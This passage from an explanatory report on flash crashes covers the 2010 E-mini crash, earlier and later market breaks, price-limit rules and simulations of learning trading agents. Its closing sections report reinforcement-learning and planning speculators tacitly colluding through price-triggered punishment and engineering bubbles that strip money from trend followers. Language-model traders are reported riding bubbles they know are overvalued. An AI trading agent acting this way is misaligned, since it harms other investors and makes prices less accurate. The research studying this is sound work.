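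The High Frequency Traders kept to their usual pattern during the crash. They bought during the first minutes of the fall, which slowed it, and then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as the price dropped further. *The Flash Crash*, a later draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. Their holdings were too small to have caused the fall, or to have prevented it unless they had traded very differently.

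Their ordinary strategy helps to explain this. High Frequency Traders normally made about 34 percent of the purchases that accepted an existing offer. Just before the price rose, their share of the last 100 contracts at the old price was 58 percent, and at the new price it fell to 15 percent. They took the last good offers before slower traders could withdraw them, and did the same with buy orders before the price fell. In a calm market this costs slower traders a little money, but when buyers are scarce it also removes some of the last buy orders.

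Each firm had good reason to limit its holdings, since nobody knew at 2:45 that the price would recover. A contract bought at 1,056.00 was worth $3,387.50 more by 3:06. A trader that held on would have profited and softened the crash, but could have been ruined if the fall had continued.

### Why market makers keep too little capacity

In a 2008 model by the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, intermediaries can be unprepared for a large sale even when all of them act sensibly. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise it, being in the market all the time is costly, so market makers take on too little risk to absorb a large, temporary imbalance. A crash can then happen without bad news, even when everyone's needs to buy and sell would cancel out over time, because the traders with offsetting needs are not all in the market at once.

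A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the logic. On an ordinary day sellers offer 600 more contracts than buyers want, and 20 market makers take 30 each. They buy at a discount of one point as payment for the risk, and the discount grows in proportion to the number of contracts each has to hold. If half of it merely offsets the risk, each market maker gains

½ × 1 point × 30 contracts × $50 = $750 a day.

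Once in 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, the imbalance is 30,000 contracts. Each market maker must then take 1,500 contracts and demands a discount of 50 points. It gains $1.875 million, or about $190 a day averaged over the 10,000 days. If staying in the market costs $940 a day, 20 market makers roughly break even and a 21st would lose money.

With 200 market makers, the rare sale would lower the price by only 5 points. But each would hold a tenth as many contracts at a tenth of the discount, and would gain about $9 a day against its cost of $940. Market makers would leave until about 20 remained, and the market would again be exposed to a 50-point fall.

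In this example, the number of market makers is in equilibrium, since no one gains by joining or leaving. The crash follows from that equilibrium, but the crash price is not an equilibrium, because many people would buy at a 50-point discount. The price recovers once they have had time to arrive.

The equilibrium is not necessarily Pareto-inferior either. The extra 180 market makers would cost about $169,000 a day and save sellers about $34,000, counting both ordinary days and the rare crash. More capacity would be worth paying for only if crashes also greatly harmed others, such as small investors with stop-loss orders.

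The records from 6 May fit the theory in one important respect, because the intermediaries' limit of 6,000 contracts was far below the imbalance of nearly 34,000. *‘Flash Crash’* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) calls this evidence of limited capacity to bear risk. The gap shows that capacity was small, but not that firms had chosen it in the way Huang and Wang describe.

### One-sided selling and broken arbitrage

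Market makers may also have withdrawn because they feared that sellers knew something they did not. A market maker that buys from a better-informed seller will probably see the price fall before it can resell. Researchers call such trading toxic order flow. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) found order flow to be abnormally toxic in the hours before the crash.

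Their measure divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the gap between the volume initiated by buyers and by sellers. If sellers initiated trades for 7,000 contracts in a block of 10,000 and buyers initiated trades for the other 3,000, the gap is 40 percent. A large gap might mean sellers have inside knowledge, but it might also mean a large fund is hedging. The measure can help explain why the order book was already thin at 2:32, but not why the price fell so far a few minutes later or why it recovered.

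Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* focuses on arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a near equivalent, where it is expensive. SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the S&P 500, is a near equivalent of the E-mini. If E-minis become cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the gap closes. Their trades let a seller of futures reach buyers in the stock market, but also spread the fall in price from futures to stocks.

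Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this link broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and was not restored until about 2:53:33. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that at one point the lowest offer for E-minis was more than 1 percent below the highest bid for SPY. The fund sold most of its 75,000 contracts after the link broke, when it could reach only buyers in the E-mini market. Yueshen estimates that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the value of the sale.

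Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The E-mini's steep fall had begun at about 2:42, more than two minutes before the link broke, so broken arbitrage explains the last plunge and the fund's heavy losses better than it explains the start of the crash.

It is also unclear why arbitrage stopped. A communications failure before the halt seems unlikely. Aldrich and colleagues found that, until the halt, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey responded to price changes in Chicago within the usual 7 or 8 milliseconds, about twice the time light needs for the journey. The response then disappeared until about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. They had been buying E-minis and selling SPY throughout the decline, and could not unwind those trades without a rebound.

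Aldrich and colleagues also found that the public data feed began reporting SPY trades late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started soon afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the prices they saw. The researchers describe this explanation as preliminary, and heavy trading could itself have caused the delay. If the explanation is right, the five-second halt may have contributed less to the recovery than the official report suggests.

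### Fixed rules and one company's choice

The fund's program followed a fixed rule. It did not learn, so it could not detect that its own sales were adding to the volume that set its pace. It could also sell more when the price rose without learning, because a limit order fills only when a buyer reaches its price. The crash is therefore evidence about rules that interact badly at high speed. It provides little evidence about programs that discover strategies for themselves, which later experiments with trading agents examine.

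A different selling rule would probably have helped. The company's earlier sale took over five hours, and a price limit would have stopped or slowed the program as the market fell. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion, the program's role in the crash looks like an accident, because one careful decision could have made the crash much less likely. But the program would have done less damage in a market with more buyers, and no single high-frequency trader could have made up for the shortage.

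The company also had good reason to choose differently because, unlike sellers who collude, it was one of the main losers. Small investors also lost when their stop-loss orders sold shares at absurdly low prices, while people who bought at the bottom gained. Automation made all this happen within minutes, but large sales moved prices long before trading was automated. In 1971 the economist Fischer Black predicted that they would continue to do so whatever the technology. Earlier crashes are a better test of how much difference automation made.

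### Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini's price. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. He used spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them.

According to the National Law Review, Sarao's program placed several large sell orders a few price levels above the current price, so other traders saw what looked like a large supply of contracts. As the price fell, the program moved the orders down with it, always keeping them slightly too high to be filled. Sarao typically cancelled them after several minutes and traded at the artificially low price.

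He pleaded guilty in November 2016 and agreed to pay the government $12.9 million, his profits from illegal trading (Fortune, 2016). The CFTC (2016) found in its order that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors asked her to spare him more time in prison because of his "extraordinary cooperation" (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

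A finding that Sarao manipulated the price that day does not establish that he caused the crash. According to the criminal complaint, his program usually added 2,400 contracts to the sell side, spread over the fourth to seventh price steps. To estimate his influence, Aldrich and colleagues used 34 days of data from 2010 and 2011 to calculate how much an addition of that size changed the price over the next five seconds.

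The estimated effect was a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). With the index at 1,100, that is about 0.0015 points, far less than the minimum price step of 0.25. By comparison, the E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt. A second method, which followed the effect for about two minutes, gave a similarly small estimate.

These are average effects, mostly from ordinary days, and the same orders may have mattered more on a volatile afternoon. In the half hour before the crash, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than usual, and the excess was deep in the order book, where Sarao placed his. Experts working for the government concluded that such imbalances do affect prices significantly. Nobody outside the trading firms involved knows which signals their programs monitored. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao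 caused the crash, but concede that some programs may have monitored his orders and prompted other traders to leave the market.

Writers who cite the Flash Crash as harm without malice therefore have to make an exception for Sarao. He wanted small price falls that he could exploit, and nothing suggests that he intended or foresaw a collapse. If his orders had almost no effect, the crash can still be called non-malicious. If they were decisive, misuse was part of the cause, but the crash is still evidence of structural risk, because a market that one fairly small trader could bring down would be "alarmingly fragile", as Aldrich and colleagues put it. Removing him would have left it just as vulnerable to the next large order.

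## Market breaks before and since 2010

On 6 May 2010, the E-mini fell to its low in 13 minutes and recovered in about 20 more. Markets had collapsed without obvious news long before computers traded in them, and they have done so again since 2010. Comparing these collapses helps separate the effects of automation from the way markets ordinarily behave when traders are nervous.

| Date and market | Largest fall | Time to the low | Recovery | Trigger |
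|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 May 1962, Dow | 7.9% | about 7½ trading hours | under 5 trading hours | None found |
| 19 October 1987, Dow | 22.6% | one day | more than a year | Disputed |
| 6 May 2010, E-mini | 6.4% | 13 minutes | about 20 minutes | A large sale, disputed |
| 15 October 2014, US Treasury notes | 0.16 points of yield | 6 minutes | mostly within 5 minutes | None found |
| 24 August 2015, largest S&P 500 fund | 7.8% | 5 minutes after the opening | partial, down 4.2% at the close | Fears about China |
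| 7 October 2016, sterling | about 9% | minutes | mostly within minutes | No single cause |

### Selling by hand in 1962

On Monday 28 May 1962 the Dow fell 5.7 percent. It kept falling until noon on Tuesday, then rose, and by Thursday morning, after a holiday, it was back above the previous Friday's close. The SEC's special study of the securities markets covered the episode in a chapter, *The Market Break of May 1962* (1963). Its staff could not identify a cause and found no evidence of manipulation.

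People handled the orders and could not keep up. The ticker tape, which carried prices to brokers around the country, ran so late on Monday that the day's last trade appeared almost two and a half hours after the close. At 1 p.m. on Tuesday, the published Dow was down 13.61 points for the day, although actual trades put it up 7.72 points, so investors were seeing a fall that had already ended. The comparable delay in 2010 reached 90 seconds.

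Stop-loss orders made the fall worse, as they did in 2010. On Monday, 70 percent of the public's sell orders were to sell at whatever price was available, and another 8 percent were stop orders. Most buyers had set a maximum price. One of the exchange's market makers testified that stop orders, "as much as anything, were responsible for the decline". Some dealers outside the exchange stopped making markets in certain shares.

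The 1962 crash shows that delayed price reports, automatic selling and dealers pulling back can cause a sudden crash and recovery without any computers. The big difference in 2010 was speed. Prices fell for about 35 times as long in 1962, which gave people time to intervene. On the Tuesday morning of the 1962 crash, several large brokerage firms wired their branches to suggest buying good shares at the new prices. The 2010 fall ended too quickly for anyone to send such a message.

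### Portfolio insurance in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow lost 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many investigators blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which funds followed a formula to sell as the market fell and buy as it rose. Funds used it to try to limit their losses more cheaply than by buying options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price.

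In a simplified version, a fund with $100 million aims never to fall below $80 million, so it has a cushion of $20 million. Its rule is to hold four times the cushion in shares, or $80 million, and the rest in cash. If the market drops 5 percent, the shares lose $4 million and the cushion shrinks to $16 million. The rule now allows only $64 million in shares, so the fund must sell $12 million of its remaining $76 million in shares, or 15 percent of its original holding.

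This works if someone else is willing to buy. But a member of the presidential commission that investigated the crash recalls in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that funds were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way. If funds holding $60 billion all used the rule above, they would have to sell $9 billion after a 5 percent fall. Their sales would push the market lower, and they would then have to sell more.

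The commission, led by the former senator Nicholas Brady, concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse both directly and indirectly, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Staff at the CFTC (1988) disagreed, arguing that the theory of a downward spiral relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. They thought selling by portfolio insurers could explain at most a brief, limited shift between futures and share prices, and that this shift resulted from a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth.

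The slow recovery gives the CFTC's argument some support. If formula selling had been the only problem, buyers should have pushed prices back up once it stopped, as they did in 2010. But the crash itself may also have slowed the recovery, since a crash can frighten investors into paying less for years.

If the Brady commission was right, 1987 is a better example of structural risk than 2010. Each fund was following a sensible rule, and the danger came from how many funds followed it. A fund with $1 billion in shares that gave up the rule would have reduced the selling by insured funds by less than 2 percent. People carried out the rule, many by shouting orders in a Chicago trading pit, so this kind of risk can arise whenever people or machines follow similar rules.

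### US Treasury notes, 15 October 2014

US government debt trades in one of the world's largest markets, and prices there seldom move far without news. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell from 2.02 percent at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86 percent at 9:39, then climbed back to 1.99 percent by 9:45. Yields fall when prices rise, so this was a burst of buying followed by a burst of selling, which moved the note's price roughly 1.4 percent each way.

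The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) presents the findings of staff from five American agencies. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but based on past reactions, a surprise of that size would be expected to lower the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points. Since 1998 the yield had moved further within a day only three times, each after important news about economic policy.

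Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money using automated programs, mostly at high speed, normally did more than half the trading. Their share of electronic trading in the ten-year note rose to about 74 percent while its price was climbing. Some of their programs kept offering notes for sale, as a market maker should, while others bought aggressively. Most of this buying added to positions the programs already held, so it was not just market makers covering what they had sold.

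The order book was already thin, with about a fifth of its usual depth between 9:30 and 9:45. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but quoted smaller amounts, while banks widened the gap between theirs and for a time offered almost nothing for sale.

The investigators found no large order or change in holdings that could explain the round trip, and nothing equivalent to the mutual fund's sale in 2010. No single firm could clearly have prevented the event by behaving better. Of these cases, it comes closest to a break for which no one firm was responsible, although the investigators called their findings preliminary and their data incomplete. The harm was small. Trading never stopped, and the platforms they examined cancelled no trades.

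They raised the broader possibility that fast electronic trading makes a market cheaper to use on ordinary days but exposes it to rare, severe disruptions. The same trade-off appears in Huang and Wang's model, in which market makers keep enough capacity for a normal day but too little for an exceptional one.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar and regained most of the loss within minutes. Investigators at the Bank for International Settlements found no single cause. Few people trade sterling at that hour, and some of the selling was mechanical, including stop-loss orders and sales by banks hedging currency options.

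CME's automatic pause in sterling futures trading, a safeguard it had also applied to the E-mini in 2010, may have made the fall in sterling worse. Most currency trading takes place elsewhere and continued, but some firms that relied on the futures price to set their own quotes withdrew, leaving fewer buyers.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

Automated trading can also cause large losses through a much simpler failure, such as an incomplete software update. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new software but left old code on one of its eight servers. When trading opened, that server kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight bought and sold 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

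This was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The software did not do what Knight wanted, and a proper check of the eighth server would have prevented the loss, most of which fell on Knight. In 2010, by contrast, the mutual fund's program did what its users told it to do. News reports that group the two events as "computer glitches" hide this difference, and better software testing would address only the Knight failure.

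### Limits on how far a price can move

After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators changed market rules to limit the damage that one bad order, or many ordinary ones, could do. During the crash, some shares had traded at one cent or $100,000 because market makers, who were required to post prices at all times, could meet that requirement with "stub quotes", prices so extreme that nobody was expected to accept them. Since December 2010, market makers have had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best available price.

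Regulators also introduced circuit breakers for single shares. At first, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that these breakers halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades, and that the auctions held when trading resumed worked poorly. From 2013, exchanges replaced them with limit up-limit down, which prevents trades at extreme prices.

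The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the price limits work. A computer sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies and heavily traded funds, the band is 5 percent either way, so if the average is $25.00, no one can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel it. If they don't, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

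Under these rules, Accenture's shares, which stood at $39.98 before their collapse in 2010, could not have fallen below about $38 without a pause. A five-minute pause gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense, much as slow trading did in 1962 without a rule requiring it.

Circuit breakers for the whole market are older. The Brady commission called for them, as Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported, and exchanges adopted them that year. By 2010 the first threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash did not reach. The Federal Register (2021) sets out the version in force since the revision of 2012, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

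| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

### 24 August 2015: halts that got in each other's way

The new rules were first severely tested on Monday 24 August 2015, when shares around the world were falling because investors feared a slowdown in China. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary of what followed. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. More than a fifth of the stocks in the index fell at least 10 percent in the first 15 minutes of trading.

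The market-wide breaker arguably should have halted trading, which it does when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, but the official index never fell that far. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's prices for the rest. If every share has fallen 8 percent but a third of the index by value has not opened, the published fall is only about 5.3 percent, close to the largest published fall of 5.2 percent.

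The slow openings also made funds hard to price. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but their trades become risky when many of those shares are not trading on their main exchange. Slow openings don't fully explain the volatility, though. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that a fund holding the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30.

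Trading halted 1,278 times that day, mostly in funds. Many funds had fallen much further than the shares they held, so a sharp rebound would have been natural. But NYSE Arca, where many funds are listed, restricted how far a price could move in the auction that ended a halt. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff found these limits slowed the recovery and may have caused further delays.

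Suppose a fund worth $100 has fallen to $70 when trading stops. The reopening auction can raise the price by at most 5 percent, so trading resumes at $73.50. Buyers then push the price up 10 percent, the limit of the wider band that applied early in the day, and trading stops again at $80.85. The fund reopens at $84.89, stops at $93.38, reopens at $98.05 and then returns to $100. The auction limit and the price band are each sensible, but together they cause two extra pauses during the recovery, and for at least ten minutes anyone who needs to sell either cannot or receives too little.

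Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, looked for what distinguished the 302 of 1,569 funds that paused trading that day. In a sample of 926 funds, the quarter of funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The same comparison gave a ratio of five for the loss of orders from the book and 21 for how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. A fund's size and its usual depth of orders did not predict a pause.

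The role of automated traders that morning is less clear than in 2014. Gerig and Murphy note that these traders are most active in funds that follow the index, but cite evidence that they can calm a stressed market or disturb it further. The clearest failures were in rules that people had written for separate exchanges, and in an opening procedure that was slow partly because it was not automated.

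Regulators and exchanges then changed the reopening rules. Amendment 12 to the limit up-limit down plan set common guidelines for resuming trading after a pause, according to Markets Media. NYSE also widened its auction limits and stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

### The breakers in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March the S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened. The exchanges, which were then asking the SEC to make the rules permanent, concluded from their own review that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without halts. The S&P 500 still closed between 5.2 and 12 percent down on each of the four days, as one would expect when bad news rather than a shortage of buyers is driving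 prices.

The review also showed that the markets were still not fully linked. CME learned of each breach on a conference call and then halted its futures by hand. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

### How often small crashes happen

Large breaks are too rare to show a trend, and counts of small ones, which are common, depend heavily on how a break is defined. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and early 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. Most affected a single share and ended before a person could have noticed them.

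The best current figures are the counts of limit up-limit down pauses. These rose 12.8 percent in 2024, to 8,787, and 22.5 percent in 2025, to 10,763, or about 43 per trading day. But about 65 percent of the 2025 pauses were in shares priced at $3 or more that belong to neither the S&P 500 nor the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies. Among large companies in those indexes, pauses fell from roughly 0.8 a day to 0.4.

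These counts do not establish that flash crashes are becoming more frequent. Trading in a share also pauses when its price rises sharply, or when it falls for good reason, such as after the company announces terrible results. Because a pause interrupts a fall, nobody can tell how many of the 10,763 pauses prevented a crash.

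## Trading agents that learn

Economists have simulated financial markets in which traders learn by trial and error, like the Q-learning sellers and unlike the selling program of 2010. Depending on the market, these traders collude either by trading too little, which makes prices less accurate, or by trading too much, which inflates bubbles and then bursts them.

### A market with two informed speculators

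Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate a market where a new asset trades in every period and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. The asset is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Four kinds of trader take part:

- Two speculators know in advance what the asset will be worth and choose how much to buy or sell.
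- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for instance because they need cash.
- A large group of investors ignores news about the asset. They buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price. It wants to hold little of the asset itself and, to a lesser extent, to keep the price close to the true value.

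In the main setting, the investors who ignore news sell 500 units for every increase of 1 in the price. The price then comes out almost exactly at

price = 1 + (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders) / 500

Suppose the asset will be worth 2. Both speculators want to buy, but each purchase raises the price that both of them pay. Without noise, the formula gives these results:

| Units bought | Price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
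|---|---|---|---|
| 167 each (competition) | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 125 each (perfect cartel) | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| First buys 188, second 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

Speculators collude by limiting their trades, and each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues measure the success of collusion with the same profit gain Δ as in the pricing experiments, but a perfect cartel earns only 12.5 percent more than competing speculators, compared with about 51 percent more in the logit market.

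### Punishment triggered by prices

The speculators can see the price but not each other's orders. If the asset was worth 2 and both held back, the price should have been about 1.50, so a price of 1.63 suggests that somebody bought more. In a price-trigger strategy, speculators hold back as long as the price stays close to the level they expect. If it moves too far from that level, they trade competitively for a while.

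This works only if the price reveals what the speculators did. If the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, they typically move the price by 0.0002, and the extra 0.125 from cheating is obvious. If the standard deviation is 100, they typically move it by 0.2, which hides the cheating.

Dou and colleagues prove that a second condition is necessary: enough investors must ignore the news. If few do, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's true value from the orders it receives. Large orders then reveal what the speculators know, so they trade cautiously even when they compete, and the price contains too little information about their orders for either to monitor the other. In their July 2024 draft, they call this condition low price efficiency, because investors who ignore news keep the price from fully reflecting what the asset is worth.

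When both conditions held, Q-learning speculators reached a Δ of about 0.75, or profits roughly 10 percent above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers let the programs settle and then added an unexpected random order that moved the price. An order 0.25 percent the size of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading. After orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent, both speculators traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. This fits the theory, which predicts that speculators will ignore small disturbances and punish all larger ones about equally.

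They also removed the previous price from the programs' memory, and Δ fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the speculators' high profits depended on watching the price.

The programs learn the strategy without modeling their rival's behavior. While they still choose mostly at random, large orders earn the most, so both learn to place them. Once both do, large orders earn less, and the programs lower their estimates of those profits. Through occasional experiments, they then find that smaller orders do better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Both programs begin to place smaller orders after such periods, which keeps the next price movement moderate and reinforces the pattern. After a large price movement, large orders remain the better choice and serve as the punishment.

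Punishment was the main mechanism only when the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation below about 3 units. The speculators' orders total 250 or more when the asset's value is one standard deviation from its average, so random trading was only about 1 percent as large. Real markets probably seldom have so little random trading.

The simulations also separate the two conditions less clearly than the theory does. With few investors who ignore news, collusion through punishment failed even at a noise level of 0.1. But speculators' orders in that market are about a hundredth the size of those in the main market, so noise of 0.1 matters as much there as noise of 10 does in the main market, a level at which something else was already replacing punishment.

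### A shared bias towards caution

In noisy markets, the speculators still earned more than they would have under competition, but they no longer punished each other. When the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively for a period, the other did not react.

An example shows what replaced punishment. The asset is again worth 2, the rival buys 125 units, and the noise traders either sell or buy 200.

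| Speculator's order | Profit if noise traders sell | Profit if noise traders buy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 units | 145 | −5 | 70 |
| 125 units | 113 | 13 | 63 |

The larger order earns more on average, but its profit varies more. After a run of bad luck, a program's estimate for the larger order drops below its estimate for the smaller one. The program then nearly stops placing large orders, so it never corrects the low estimate. After a run of good luck the estimate is too high, but the program keeps placing large orders, and their results bring the estimate back down. Both programs therefore end up favouring smaller orders, and each profits because the other does too.

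Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". More noise lowers Δ when punishment sustains it but raises Δ when the bias does. More patient speculators collude more successfully through punishment, but patience has almost no effect on the bias.

A better trader could exploit the second kind of speculator. In the example, a trader that buys 188 units instead of 125 raises its average profit by 12.5 percent, and no other trader retaliates. The pricing programs that learned badly had the same weakness.

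The columnist Aaron Brown rejects the word collusion for both mechanisms. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in the study by Dou and colleagues, who deny any "agreement, communication, or intent" in their abstract. They define collusion by its results: the speculators earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain for a period by trading more at the others' expense. Harrington's stricter definition includes price-triggered punishment but not a shared bias.

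The distinction matters to regulators because the obvious remedy for one mechanism may strengthen the other. Dou and colleagues warn that restricting a program's memory or complexity could prevent punishment but worsen the bias towards caution.

### Who loses, and what happens to prices

Trading in this market only moves money around, so the speculators' profits are other traders' losses. The market maker roughly breaks even in each of these simulations:

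| Standard deviation of noise orders | Each speculator | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | about −125 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion. Two competing speculators would earn about 49 each, or 98 together, because they know what the asset is worth. In the market with the least noise, collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108 that other investors lose.

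Collusion also makes prices less accurate. When the asset is worth 2, competing speculators push the price to 1.67, an error of 0.33. At a Δ of 0.75, the price reaches only about 1.58, so the error is a quarter larger. Dou and colleagues point out that collusion sustained by punishment is paradoxical, because speculators need informative prices to monitor each other, but their collusion makes prices less informative.

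The reported fall in liquidity is harder to interpret. Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how little of an extra random order the market maker holds, and on that measure a perfect cartel of two would halve it. But in the main setting the market maker holds less than a millionth of each extra unit with or without collusion, because the other investors absorb the rest. Liquidity is more usually measured by how far an order moves the price, which is practically the same in both cases, at 0.002 per unit.

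With more speculators, Δ generally fell and prices became more accurate. Nine speculators colluded much less successfully than two.

### Speculators that plan a bubble

In the first study, speculators made prices respond too little. In a later paper by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), learning speculators make prices overshoot. The paper adds positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and gives the speculators a planning module so they can consider how a trade today will change the market they face later. Knowledge at Wharton covered the work for a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

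A hypothetical example shows how such speculators can profit. An asset is worth 100, and its price rises by 1 for every 10 units bought.

1. Two speculators buy 50 units each, at an average price of 105. The price reaches 110.
2. The rise attracts trend followers, who buy 80 units at an average of 114. The price reaches 118.
3. The speculators sell their 100 units at an average of 113 and earn 800 between them. The price falls to 108.
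4. The trend followers sell at an average of 104 and lose 800. The price is back at 100.

The price rises 18 percent and then collapses, although the asset's value never changes. Speculators can also run the scheme in reverse, driving the price down so that trend followers sell too cheaply. The model includes arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against such a movement, but their capital is limited.

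Coordinating on a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each speculator can earn more by selling first. In the example, a speculator that sells its 50 units before the other earns 525 and its partner earns 275, instead of 400 each. If no large bubble forms, speculators have little means of punishing whoever prevented it.

In the simulations, the planning speculators overcame both obstacles without communicating, using what Dou, Goldstein and Ji call compounded price-trigger rules. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created and exploited bubbles. According to Goldstein (2026), the speculators' coordinated selling led to crash-like reversals and made prices more volatile.

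De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify the trades of investors who chase trends. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents in a market where a formula sets the price. Whether these agents learn to amplify trends depends partly on where their learning starts. In the same theory, market makers withdraw when stress reaches a certain level, and because of hysteresis they do not return as soon as it falls back to that level. A short shock could therefore leave a market without liquidity for some time.

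Language models also join bubbles without learning the strategy by trial and error. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) uses another model to classify the written reasoning of language-model traders in a simulated market. During bubbles, the traders wrote more about speculating on further price rises and following momentum. The paper concludes that they often recognised that the asset was overvalued and bet on getting out in time. They also wrote more about the difficulty of timing their exit relative to other traders, the obstacle that the planning speculators had to overcome.

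### How software could speed up a run

Automated agents could also make a crisis faster without colluding or causing it. Suppose many lenders have money in the same bank. A lender earns 5 if it stays and the others do too, loses 50 if it stays while the others withdraw, and loses 2 if it withdraws now. If p is the chance that the others will withdraw, staying is better only when

5 × (1 − p) − 50 × p > −2

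which means p must be below about 13 percent. Any news that pushes every lender's estimate above that level starts a run, even if the bank was sound. Withdrawing is then each lender's best response, although all of them would have been better off staying. A run is therefore a Pareto-inferior equilibrium for the lenders themselves, which price collusion is not for the sellers.

People may take hours or days to notice the news, consult each other and act. Programs that watch the same data could all reach the 13 percent threshold within seconds, before a central bank could offer emergency loans. Speed can also help, because programs that predict the others will stay have no reason to leave and may calm the market sooner. The danger is greatest when the news is bad enough to make leaving look sensible and many programs interpret it the same way.

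The type of program also matters. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well, but they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors understood the structure of the problem but formed different beliefs about it, so their behaviour was less coordinated and harder to predict. Such differences in belief can slow a run on a fund, but they also make it harder for a regulator to predict when one will start.

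### What regulators fear and what anyone has observed

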